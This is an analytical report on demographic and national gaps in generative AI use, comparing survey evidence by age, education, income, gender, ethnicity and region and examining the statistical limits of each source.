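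Public services are a clearer case because people may have no choice there. The evidence is more about digital services in general than about AI. The Norwegian consumer research institute SIFO (2025) found that people aged 61 to 100 had much better access to the internet than in 2014, mainly through smartphones, and needed less help with it. Even so, six in ten thought that older people were being forced to take part digitally. One in four, and one in three of the very oldest, had experienced what SIFO calls digital discrimination. If public agencies replace telephone lines and counters with chatbots, older people could be shut out of services they use now. While the old channels stay open, they lose much less by not using AI.

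Older people's disadvantage with fraud may have little to do with whether they use AI themselves. Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages or imitate a relative's voice, even when the victim has never used a chatbot. Avoiding AI might protect people from a few scams, such as fake AI apps. But people who don't know what the technology can produce may be easier to deceive. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 20% of Americans 65 and over had heard a lot about chatbots, against 66% of under-30s. None of these surveys links AI use to fraud losses, so it remains unknown whether using chatbots makes older people harder to cheat.

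## Differences by education and income

The OECD put the gaps in generative AI use by education and by income at around 21 percentage points each in 2025, less than half the gap by age. In the European Union the education gap is wider, and most of it is between graduates and everyone else. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, gives the latest Eurostat figures for 2025. In the previous three months, 49.0% of people with high education (a university degree or similar) had used generative AI, compared with 25.7% of those with medium education (upper secondary school) and 22.3% of those with low education (anything less).

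In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. In NORC's latest figures by education, collected in November 2025 and published in 2026, 78% of Americans with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 60% of those with some college and 50% of those with no education beyond high school. In both surveys, the top group was about 1.6 times as likely to use AI as the bottom group. In the EU, people with high education were 2.2 times as likely to use it as people with low education.

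Price does not seem to explain much of the American income gap. Gottfried and colleagues also asked about devices that people have to buy. Smartwatches had reached 47% of upper-income and 31% of lower-income adults, and smart speakers 46% and 27%. These gaps of 16 and 19 points are smaller than the 25-point gap for chatbots, most of which have free versions. If cost were the main obstacle, the device gaps would probably be larger. Lower-income adults had also heard less about chatbots. A fifth had heard nothing at all, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

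### Separating education from income

A raw gap in AI use between income groups can arise from education alone. Suppose that 70% of graduates and 45% of everyone else use AI, whatever their income. If graduates make up 70% of the richest group and 15% of the poorest, about 63% of the richest group and 49% of the poorest will use AI. That 14-point gap would be due entirely to education.

Ford and Ford tried to separate the effects of education and income in their regression on the June 2025 Census data. They sorted the 7,209 respondents into seven household income brackets, four education levels and six age bands. The baseline groups were households with incomes under $25,000, people who never went to college, and adults under 30.

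| Group | Households using AI | Raw difference from baseline (points) | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 39.2% | baseline | baseline |
| $25,000 to $34,999 | 42.9% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| $35,000 to $49,999 | 44.9% | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 56.7% | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 59.2% | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 66.4% | 27.2 | 16.0 |
| $150,000 or more | 76.3% | 37.1 | 20.9 |
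| No college | 41.9% | baseline | baseline |
| Some college | 55.4% | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | 70.6% | 28.7 | 14.7 |
| Graduate degree | 79.7% | 37.8 | 25.8 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 68.6% | baseline | baseline |
| Aged 70 or over | 37.4% | −31.2 | −32.6 |

The raw gap between the top and bottom groups is 37 points for income and 38 for education. Adjusting for the other traits removes over two-fifths of the income gap but only about a third of the education gap, so education looks like the stronger predictor. The survey cannot establish that difference, however, because the statistics Ford and Ford report imply margins of error of about 8 points on the adjusted income gap and 6 on the adjusted education gap, and the two ranges overlap. The comparison also depends on where the brackets fall. The lowest education group contains 37% of adults, so it is less extreme than the lowest income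 bracket, which contains 19%.

The age gap in AI use does not shrink when Ford and Ford adjust for education and income, so these factors, at least as measured in this survey, do not explain why older Americans use AI less.

### Why income matters little below $50,000

AI use barely rises with income across the three lowest income brackets. After adjustment, use among households with $35,000 to $49,999 is only 5 points higher than among those with less than $25,000, a difference that Ford and Ford could not distinguish from zero. Use is 10 points higher in the next bracket, then hardly changes up to $150,000. Only the richest households are clearly further ahead.

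Ford and Ford take this as evidence that subsidies for devices and internet connections would miss the main problem. An extra $10,000 matters more to a household living on $20,000 than to one living on $120,000, so if people were going without AI because they could not afford it, use should rise fastest among the poorest households. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that use is flat below $50,000 is weaker than it looks. The second and third brackets contain only 7% and 9% of adults, and the margins of error on their estimates are about 11 and 9 points. A survey of this size could easily miss a real rise of 10 points between the poorest households and those just under $50,000.

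If the flat stretch is real, people's jobs may explain it. At low incomes, one household often has more money than another because someone works longer hours or draws a larger pension. A cleaner who moves from part-time to full-time work may double her income without taking on any tasks that AI could help with. Households more often get past $50,000 because someone has an office job or two people are earning. Ford and Ford's model doesn't include occupation or the number of adults in the household.

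The omission of household size matters because the Census question covered the whole household. A couple is more likely than a single person to have two incomes and to include an AI user, so some of the jump at $50,000 could reflect the difference between one-adult and two-adult households. Children may have a similar effect, since about 12% of households had used AI for schoolwork.

The household question probably makes the education gap look smaller than it is. The survey recorded the respondent's own education but the whole household's AI use, so a man who left school at 18 counts as a user if his wife, a graduate, uses ChatGPT. Many couples have similar levels of schooling, which limits this effect. The question is also likely to inflate the income gap, so education's lead over income may be larger among individuals than in Ford and Ford's results. The survey cannot show how AI use is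 divided within a home, so a poor household in which one teenager uses a chatbot counts the same as a rich one in which everybody does.

### Students and the education gap

Age also distorts raw comparisons by education. Eurostat classifies people by the highest level of education they have completed, so a 17-year-old preparing for university counts as having low education, as does a 70-year-old who left school at 14. In Czechia, 47.2% of people with low education used generative AI in 2025, compared with 35.4% of the population as a whole. Watanabe found the same pattern in Latvia (42.4% against 33.4%), Lithuania (44.0% against 36.9%) and, narrowly, Estonia (47.6% against 46.6%).

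The likely reason is that many people with low education in these countries are teenagers still at school. Watanabe did not test this explanation, but a rough calculation shows that it could account for the pattern. The median rate of AI use among students in the countries Watanabe studied was 85.5%. If students made up 45% of Czechs with low education and used AI at that rate, the other 55% would need a rate of only about 16% to bring the group's average to 47.2%. The gap between graduates and people who had left education early would then be about 40 points, compared with the published gap of 9 points between Czechs with high and low education.

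In Portugal, 63.4% of people with high education used generative AI, compared with 14.6% of those with low education. The gap was 49 points, compared with less than 5 in Latvia. Portugal has many older people who left school early, so students make up a smaller share of its low-education group. Much of the difference between the two countries' gaps is probably due to the age of people with low education, rather than to a larger effect of schooling.

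Students also affect the EU averages. They raise the rate of the low-education group, and university students who have not yet graduated raise the rate of the medium group. The steps between levels could therefore look quite different among adults who have finished studying. In the EU averages, the gap between medium and low education is only 3.4 points, which suggests that finishing secondary school makes almost no difference and only a degree counts. A working paper from Eurofound, an EU agency, also noted a threshold at university level. Watanabe reduced the problem by repeating the comparison with the internet among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students.

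American surveys have a milder version of this problem. They count a 20-year-old at university as having "some college", so young people who will soon be graduates raise that group's usage rate. Ford and Ford's adjustment for age removes some of this effect, which is one reason the lead of people with some college over those with none falls from 13.5 to 8.1 points.

### AI use at work

The education gap is wider for AI use at work than for personal use. NORC found that 74% of Americans with a bachelor's degree used AI at their workplace in November 2025, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. The gap was 36 percentage points at work and 28 for personal use.

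Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, based on a June 2025 survey of 1,163 adults, found much lower rates of professional use but a steeper gradient. A third of college graduates used generative AI in their work, compared with 20% of people with some college, 12% of high school graduates and 5% of those who had not finished high school. The share rose from 9% of people with incomes under $30,000 to 34% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. These rates cover all adults, including retired and unemployed people, so they partly reflect who has a job.

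Graduates and non-graduates also do different work. The most detailed evidence on AI use by occupation comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Employed respondents typed in their job title, saw the ten most important tasks listed for that occupation in a government database, and marked which they did and which generative AI regularly helped them with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

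The rates by occupation range from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. Chief executives (80%) and software developers (79%) are also near the top, and janitors (14%) and fast food workers (11%) are near the bottom. Most of the jobs at the top usually require a degree and pay well, while those at the bottom do neither. There would therefore be a large gap by education and income even if everyone within an occupation used AI equally often.

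Occupations with similar potential to benefit from AI can differ widely in how much they use it. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's rate of AI use from an "exposure score", which estimates how much of its work AI could speed up. The predicted rates were 54% for receptionists and 52% for chief executives, but 8% of receptionists and 80% of chief executives use AI at work. The rates for medical secretaries and bank tellers are also more than 30 percentage points below the predictions. The rate for any single occupation may be based on a few dozen people, but the pattern holds across many kinds of clerical work. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technical skills and less reason to experiment, and that rules about confidential data may stop them from using AI. Chief executives have far more freedom to decide how to work. If this is right, part of the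 income gap reflects who has permission to use AI at work, which education and income don't measure directly.

### People in the same occupation

Researchers have to compare people who do the same work to see whether education and income matter apart from the choice of job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) did this in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT's release, they invited 100,000 people in Denmark to take a survey and got about 18,000 complete responses. The sample covered 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official registers of each person's earnings, wealth, education and work history.

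Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41% of the Danish workers they studied had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Within occupations, years of schooling and high school grades were not correlated with using ChatGPT for work, so the gap by education among these workers must have come mainly from differences between occupations.

Earnings made a small difference to ChatGPT use. Humlum and Vestergaard used earnings from 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them. Their estimates imply that a worker who earned twice as much as another in the same occupation was 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT for work. Younger and less experienced workers used it more and earned less, which hides part of the relationship. The difference grows to about 6 points when age, experience, wealth and gender are held constant, but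 falls to about 3 when the workers compared also share a workplace and have similar tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret the link as a sign that more able workers started using ChatGPT first.

This evidence is old, and use has spread a great deal since. Humlum and Vestergaard also chose the 11 occupations because ChatGPT could speed up some of their tasks, so cleaners and drivers are missing. People within one of these occupations often have similar qualifications, as most lawyers do, so schooling can explain less of the variation in use. The finding that schooling did not matter is most useful as evidence about office workers in the first year of ChatGPT.

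### How much of the gap comes from jobs

Using newer data on a wider range of jobs, Bick and colleagues find that occupation accounts for less than 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work, which at first sight suggests that it explains little. In about 40% of occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers use AI, so people with the same job often differ in whether they use it.

But a factor that explains little of the variation between individuals can still explain the gap between two groups. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations where 30% use AI, and the other half in occupations where 60% do. Occupation then accounts for only 9% of the variation between individuals, because there are many users and non-users in both halves. If graduates mostly worked in the second kind of occupation and other people in the first, occupation would explain the whole gap by education, while still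 predicting poorly whether any particular person uses AI.

Bick and colleagues studied what predicted whether a worker used AI for a given task, using 55,634 worker-task pairs. The task alone explained 11.2% of the variation, and adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raised this to 12.7%. A 10-point gap in AI use between two equal-sized groups would produce about the same 1.5-point increase, which here reflects all four traits together. The education gap among people doing the same task is therefore probably much smaller than the 36-point gap NORC found at work. The measures differ, since NORC counted any use at work, but the contrast suggests that most of the education gap in work use comes from graduates having different jobs.

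The same analysis shows that some workers use AI for many of their tasks and others for none, and that this has little to do with their education, age, race or sex. When Bick and colleagues allowed for each worker's overall tendency to use AI, they could account for 44% of the variation. That tendency could reflect curiosity, skill, past experience or an employer's attitude, most of which the survey did not record.

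Differences in jobs may help explain why graduates also use AI more at home, where NORC's gap was 28 points. Bick and colleagues found evidence that people who learn to use AI for one purpose appear to carry it over to others. An accountant who learns to use a chatbot at the office, for example, may well ask it about a holiday or a tax return in the evening, while a cleaner does not get that start at work. To separate this effect from enthusiasm for AI, the researchers predicted how much each worker would use AI in their other tasks from how often other people use it for those tasks. A worker whose predicted use in other tasks was 10 points higher was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI for the task in question. Using a similar approach, they found that use at work also predicted use outside it. The method assumes that people do not choose their tasks according to how keen they are on AI,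 which may not be quite true.

Education might also affect home use directly, for example through confidence in reading and writing. The studies do not show how much each route contributes. Researchers could compare the work and personal use of graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation. Ford and Ford's closest substitute for occupation was remote work, which distinguishes only roughly between kinds of job. Remote workers were 28 points more likely than others to live in a household that used AI, and still 13 points more likely after adjustment.

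### Trends in the gaps

NORC asked the same questions three times in 2025, so its surveys give some idea of how the education gap is changing. The table compares people with a bachelor's degree to those with a high school education or less.

| NORC, 2025 | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use, bachelor's degree | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| Personal use, high school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
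| Point gap | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Work use, bachelor's degree | 58% | 63% | 74% |
| Work use, high school or less | 27% | 43% | 38% |
| Point gap | 31 | 20 | 36 |
| Odds ratio | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The gaps in personal and work use both narrowed between April and August, as less-educated people took up AI faster. They widened again between August and November, because use kept rising among graduates but stalled or fell among people with the least education. Over the whole period, the gap grew by 8 points for personal use and 5 points for work use. Both odds ratios also rose, which suggests that less-educated people were falling further behind.

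However, each survey had only about 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, split into three education groups, so chance alone could move a gap by 10 points from one survey to the next. The growth since April is within that range, and the swings in between may be mostly noise. It would take several more rounds to show whether the education gap is widening.

In a June 2025 Brookings survey, 55% of college graduates said they used AI more than they had a year earlier, compared with 27% of high school graduates and 24% of people who had not finished high school. This suggests that AI use grew more among people with more education over that year. Asking people how their own use had changed avoids comparing separate samples, but it relies on their memories of their habits, which are unreliable. People who already used AI could also give this answer if they used it more often, so the gap in the number of users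 may not have grown. Eurostat's figures start in 2025, so there is no trend to report for Europe yet.

The income gap is harder to track over time. NORC's 2026 report breaks down AI use by age, gender, education and ethnicity but not by income. The Census found a gap of 37 points in June 2025 and Pew found one of 25 points in February 2026, but these figures do not establish a trend because the two surveys asked different questions and used different income groups.

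## Differences by gender and ethnicity

In the first two years after ChatGPT's release, studies generally found that men used generative AI more than women. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found a gap in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Women were about 20% less likely than men to use the tools, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. The gap remained even when researchers gave men and women the same access, so access alone could not explain it.

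Otis and colleagues warned that the gap could reinforce itself. If women rarely use AI, companies will train their systems on data that represent women's needs poorly, making the systems less useful to women. Much of the evidence since then suggests that the gap has narrowed instead, at least in whether people use AI at all.

### The narrowing since 2024

The gender gap has changed most among ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI does not ask for users' gender, but Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from first names in *How People Use ChatGPT*. About 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names in early 2023, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Assuming equal numbers of men and women could have used ChatGPT, men were four times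 as likely as women to do so in early 2023, 1.7 times as likely a year later, and slightly less likely by mid-2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the feminine share was still growing in the first quarter of 2026.

Surveys also show the gap narrowing, though less sharply. The table compares Pew's and NORC's figures. Pew's 2024 rates are calculated from the increases of 11 points for men and 19 for women reported in EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge*.

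| Survey | Date | Men | Women | Point gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, any chatbot use | August 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 1.6 |
| | February 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1.1 |
| NORC, personal AI use | April 2025 | 55% | 43% | 12 | 1.6 |
| | August 2025 | 63% | 56% | 7 | 1.3 |
| | November 2025 | 67% | 58% | 9 | 1.5 |
| NORC, AI use at work | April 2025 | 48% | 34% | 14 | 1.8 |
| | August 2025 | 54% | 46% | 8 | 1.4 |
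| | November 2025 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 1.6 |

In Pew's data, both the percentage-point gap between men and women and the odds ratio fell, so women were catching up. Pew asked a stricter question in 2026, which may account for some of the narrowing if more men than women had tried a chatbot and stopped using it.

NORC describes its gap as narrowing, but each of these gaps has a margin of error of at least 6 points. The surveys are good evidence that men were ahead throughout 2025 but weak evidence of any trend. NORC's 9-point gap in personal use and Pew's 3-point gap three months later are also compatible, given their margins of error. The OECD's average gap across its member countries in 2025 was 4.2 points, which is closer to Pew's.

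A newer, less encouraging synthesis by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, who all worked on the 2024 one, combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, reports that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women in these studies used generative AI, which makes men 22% more likely to use it. That figure pools older and newer studies. The gap narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. At that ratio, if half of men used AI, 43% of women would.

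Part of the disagreement with Pew probably comes from differences between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where users with feminine names most outnumber those with masculine names. Users with masculine names have the largest leads in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Users with feminine names can therefore be a majority worldwide even if they are far outnumbered in some countries.

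### What the name method can miss

OpenAI takes a random sample of users' first names and looks them up in lists that link names to genders, such as the US Social Security Administration's annual ranking of baby names. It then drops every name that is not typically masculine or feminine and calculates each group's share of the rest. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* calls the result "simply a best approximation".

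The lists will assign some names to the wrong gender. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. But these errors cannot easily explain the trend, because equal error rates for men and women move the estimate towards 50% but never past it. If women were 37% of users and the lists misclassified 5% of each gender, the estimate would be 38%.

The names that OpenAI drops are a bigger problem, because the share of women may be different among the users who have them. Suppose a quarter of users have names that the lists cannot classify. If 52% of the classified users are women but 40% of the others are, women make up 49% of all users. In its country comparisons, OpenAI leaves out any country where at least half of active users have unclassifiable names, so the method may provide little information about whole regions. Some people also share an account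 or sign up under a false name.

OpenAI's data cover only accounts that individuals manage, not those that employers provide. If more men than women use ChatGPT through an employer, the data overstate women's share of users. The data also cover only ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* shows that 44% of men and 44% of women use ChatGPT, which agrees well with the name data. But more men than women use Gemini (29% to 20%), Copilot (22% to 13%), Grok (11% to 4%) and Claude (9% to 4%). The gap has closed most completely on ChatGPT, so its users are a poor guide to the gap in AI use generally.

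### Frequency, work and opinions

In *The Gender Gap in AI*, an October article about Pew's February survey, Park (2026) concludes that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates but that men use them more often. Among all adults, 27% of men and 20% of women use one daily. Among chatbot users, the shares are 54% and 43%. The 7-point gap in daily use among all adults is larger than the margin of error, unlike the 3-point gap in any use. OpenAI's estimates do not contradict this, because they count anyone who sent a message in the past week as active. Ethier also reports that women spend less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools, and that the gap is growing for the most advanced products.

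The gender gap in frequent use may be widest among young people. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that, in British survey data from 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Among people aged 18 to 24, the rates were 35.9% and 22.0%. Most of the narrowing of the gender gap among ChatGPT users came after these data were collected, so the gap among young people may be smaller now.

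Men still use AI more than women at work. NORC found a 12-point gap in November 2025, larger than the gap it found in personal use. A survey of more than 5,000 US adults for *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found that women used AI less at work and in daily life and reported less workplace training in it, according to InternetUA's *Упевненість не допомагає. Чоловіки частіше переоцінюють свої знання про ШІ* (2026).

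Occupation probably matters too. Most American receptionists and medical secretaries are women, and Bick and colleagues found that workers in both jobs use AI far less than their tasks would predict. Ford and Ford's adjusted gap of 5 points between men and women does not account for occupation.

Women may also be judged more harshly for using AI openly. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which people judged the same AI-assisted CV under the name Emily or James. Readers were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence, while one excused James as having "just needed a bit of help". A woman who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid AI at work, or not to report using it in surveys.

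Men, by contrast, may overstate their knowledge of AI. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that the Shorenstein survey included invented people in a list of AI figures, and men were more likely than women to claim to know them, although the gap in factual knowledge was small. If men also exaggerate their use, surveys overstate the gender gap in use. Overstatement may also inflate the share of men who say they are extremely or very confident in using chatbots, which was 22% in Pew's survey, compared with 15% of women.

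Men's and women's opinions of AI have not converged as their use of it has. Gottfried and colleagues found that 33% of women expected AI to affect their own lives negatively over the next 20 years and 17% positively, while men were about evenly split, with 27% expecting a negative effect and 29% a positive one. In NORC's surveys, the share of women who thought AI would make society worse rose from 51% to 59% between August and November 2025, while the share of men fell from 52% to 49%. Women's use of AI did not fall over those months, so their growing pessimism had not yet led them to give it up. Among people who don't use AI, though, women are more likely than men to have deliberately chosen not to.

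### Ethnicity in the United States

Asian Americans use AI more than any other large ethnic group, the only ethnic difference that is consistent across the surveys. The table shows the surveys' results, along with the differences from White respondents that remained after Ford and Ford adjusted for other traits.

| Group | Pew, chatbots, February 2026 | Census, household AI use, June 2025 | Census, adjusted difference from White (points) | NORC, personal AI use, November 2025 |
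|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 70% | 78.2% | +10.1 | not separate |
| White | 46% | 57.1% | baseline | 58% |
| Black | 49% | 52.2% | −2.1 | not separate |
| Hispanic | 49% | 45.2% | −4.2 | 69% |
| Other | not reported | 65.5% | +4.3 | 69%, including Asian and Black adults |

Hispanic adults trail White adults in AI use by 12 percentage points in the Census data, and lead them by 3 points in Pew's and 11 points in NORC's. The surveys differ in date, wording and whether they ask about a person or a household, but none of these differences obviously explains why the order reverses. Small samples may be partly responsible. There is no reliable evidence that Hispanic Americans use AI more or less than White Americans.

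After adjustment for age, education, income and the other traits in Ford and Ford's model, only Asian respondents still differ significantly from White respondents. Their lead falls by about half, from 21 points to 10, and a lead also remains in Pew's data after adjustment. The adjusted differences for Black and Hispanic respondents are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but their margins of error are about 12 and 7 points, so the Census data do not rule out a real gap of several points.

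Occupation could explain much of Asian Americans' remaining lead. They are over-represented in computing, where AI use is highest, and neither analysis accounts for occupation. Among employed adults, 60% of Asian Americans use chatbots for their jobs, compared with 38% overall. Pew's figure of 70% is probably too high for Asian Americans as a whole, because it leaves out people who don't speak English well, who may use AI less.

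Asian adults are also the only group in Pew's survey who expect AI to do them more good than harm, by 41% to 20%. White adults expect more harm than good, by 33% to 21%. Black and Hispanic adults also expect slightly more harm than good, but they worry less than White adults about their jobs. Among people in households that use AI, Ford and Ford found that, after adjustment, Black respondents were 13 points less likely than White respondents to worry about AI's effect on their careers, and Hispanic respondents were 11 points less likely.

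### Whether other gaps will close in the same way

The gender gap in any use of chatbots narrowed within about two years, both in the United States and among ChatGPT's users worldwide. That is too fast and too widespread for training schemes or campaigns aimed at women to be the main cause. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* found that people with better digital skills used AI more, but the difference was larger among men than among women. Skills training that reached men and women equally could therefore have raised everyone's use and widened the gap.

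A more likely cause is that ChatGPT became useful for more things. Harvard Gazette reports that personal messages grew from half of the total in June 2024 to nearly three-quarters a year later. Over roughly the same period, women became the majority of users whose names could be classified by gender. People have a reason to use a tool for everyday questions whatever their job. New female users may also have contributed to the shift by asking more personal questions.

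Men and women also share homes, families and schools, so a woman whose husband or brother uses ChatGPT can easily see what it does and ask for help. People of different education levels mix less. Graduates tend to marry and work alongside other graduates, and they do more of the work where AI is useful. The shift towards personal use has not closed the education gap so far. In NORC's data, the gender gap in personal use fell from 12 points to 9 during 2025, while the gap between graduates and people with no education beyond high school grew from 20 to 28.

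The size of the age gap is another obstacle to closing it. In Pew's data, the odds ratio between men and women fell by about 30% in 18 months. The ratio between adults under 30 and those 65 and over was about 6.5 in February 2026. At the same pace, it would take about seven years to fall to 1.1, the current ratio between men and women. Many older people also live apart from younger users, so they have fewer people to learn from.

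## Differences between countries and regions

The widest gaps between countries are larger than the gap between young and old. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), Microsoft estimated that 73.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 13.4% in Thailand and 18.8% worldwide.

### The Global North and the Global South

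Microsoft groups countries into the Global North (wealthy industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea) and the Global South (most of Africa and Latin America, and parts of Asia). The table shows its estimates since the start of 2025.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
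| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

Use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South, so the ratio between their rates hardly changed, while the gap between them widened by nearly three percentage points. The odds ratio rose slightly, so there is no sign that the South is catching up. The South's rate rose by 3.1 points in about a year. At that pace, it would take a little over two more years to reach 22.9%, the North's rate in the first half of 2025, which would put the South about three years behind. The lag would be shorter if growth in the South sped up, as growth usually does early in an S-shaped curve.

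Even so, most people who use AI probably live in the South. Microsoft's world figure implies that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so at the latest usage rates about two-thirds of users would be in the South.

Rates also differ widely within each group. Costa Rica reached 26.5% in the second half of 2025, above the North's average. Japan was at 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026, about four points below the North's average by then, according to IT之家. South Korea's rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later.

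### What Microsoft's estimates can miss

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft scales up its usage logs in 147 economies to account for people without a computer and for use on phones. The scaling matters most in poor countries, where more people go online only by phone.

Suppose that in two countries, 40% of computer owners and 10% of phone-only users use AI, but researchers assume that 20% of phone-only users do. In the first country, where 80% of internet users own a computer, the true rate is 34% and the estimate is 36%. In the second, where only 20% own one, the true rate is 16% and the estimate is 24%, so the error is four times as large. If phone-only users used AI more than the researchers assumed, the estimates would be too low instead, and the error would again be larger in the second country.

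Use of rival products is also hard to measure. Microsoft estimates that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft's data capture some of this use, since Misra and colleagues detected a sharp rise after DeepSeek's launch in early 2025. But Microsoft has to infer the use of Chinese apps on phones without Microsoft software. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's data alone could bias the results.

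European surveys allow a rough check of Microsoft's estimates. Norway's national survey found that 69% of people aged 16 to 79 used AI in 2026, whereas Microsoft's figure for the second quarter was 49.4%, even though it excludes most older people. The rankings can differ too. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 46.6% of Estonians used generative AI, 11 percentage points more than Czechs. In Microsoft's list for the second half of 2025, Czechia was 25th with 27.8%, while Estonia was not in the top 30, which ended at 26.5%. Unless Microsoft lacked data for Estonia, the two methods rank these countries in opposite orders. Microsoft's estimates are better evidence of a large gap between rich and poor countries than of any one country's position.

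### Whether poorer countries are catching up

Low-income countries are home to roughly 9% of the world's people, but Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth is using generative AI?* (2026), which Daepp and Slaughter cite, estimates that they made less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found rapid growth in poorer countries, and by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

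Even when use grows faster in poor countries than in rich ones, the gap in percentage points can widen because poor countries start from a tiny base. If use tripled from 2% to 6% in a poor country and rose from 30% to 45% in a rich one, the gap would grow from 28 to 39 points.

That arithmetic does not fully explain the difference between OpenAI's finding and Microsoft's, because in Microsoft's data the South did not grow faster even in proportional terms. OpenAI compared the poorest countries with the richest up to May 2025, while Microsoft's South includes many middle-income countries and its series begins in 2025. ChatGPT may also have spread faster in poor countries than AI products in general.

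However, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that use of Claude per head became slightly less evenly spread across countries. It measures this by dividing each country's use by its working-age population. The top 20 countries' share of use per head rose from 45% to 48% in its latest figures, from February 2026.

Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI count users. If programmers in a rich country start using Claude twice as much, that country's use per head rises without any new users. This could matter a lot, because 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer site concerned computing and mathematical tasks. Poor countries could therefore be gaining users quickly while heavier use by existing users raises rich countries' figures by more. Claude is also only one product, and its figures could reflect where Anthropic is finding customers.

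The findings suggest that generative AI use in the poorest countries grew fast from a tiny base until mid-2025. There is no good evidence that the Global South as a whole has been closing the gap since then.

### Electricity, connection and income

Microsoft attributes the gap to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. It reports that 98.1% of people in the Global North and 88.9% in the Global South have electricity, and that 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South use the internet.

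The electricity gap is too small to explain much. If the South had the North's level of electricity access, and AI use rose in proportion, its rate in early 2026 would have been about 17% instead of 15.4%. The same calculation for internet access gives about 21%, which would close nearly half of the 12.1-point gap. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that about a third of the world is still offline, mostly in lower-income and rural regions. The 21% figure is probably too high, because the people who are hardest to connect would likely use AI less than those already online. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its AI figures, so part of the link between the two comes from its method.

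Misra and colleagues found that AI use is strongly correlated with national income, but the correlation doesn't separate the effect of money from that of the connections, schools and jobs that come with it. DeepSeek's spread is some evidence that price matters, since its chatbot is entirely free and Microsoft credits this for its popularity in price-sensitive regions. But Chinese companies such as Huawei also promoted it in Africa, and people in Russia, Iran and Cuba, where American services face restrictions, may have chosen it because it was available.

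Income does not explain the differences among rich countries. The United States is 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use, with about half the rate of Singapore. Microsoft attributes the United Arab Emirates' lead to government action, including the appointment of a minister for AI in 2017. This is plausible, but the country is also small and rich, with a mainly foreign workforce, so its policies may not have the same effect elsewhere.

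### Jobs and skills

Differences in jobs probably help explain differences in AI use between countries, as they do within them. A country where most people farm or sell goods in markets has few of the computing and management jobs in which Americans use AI most. Anthropic reports that people in US states with more knowledge workers use Claude more.

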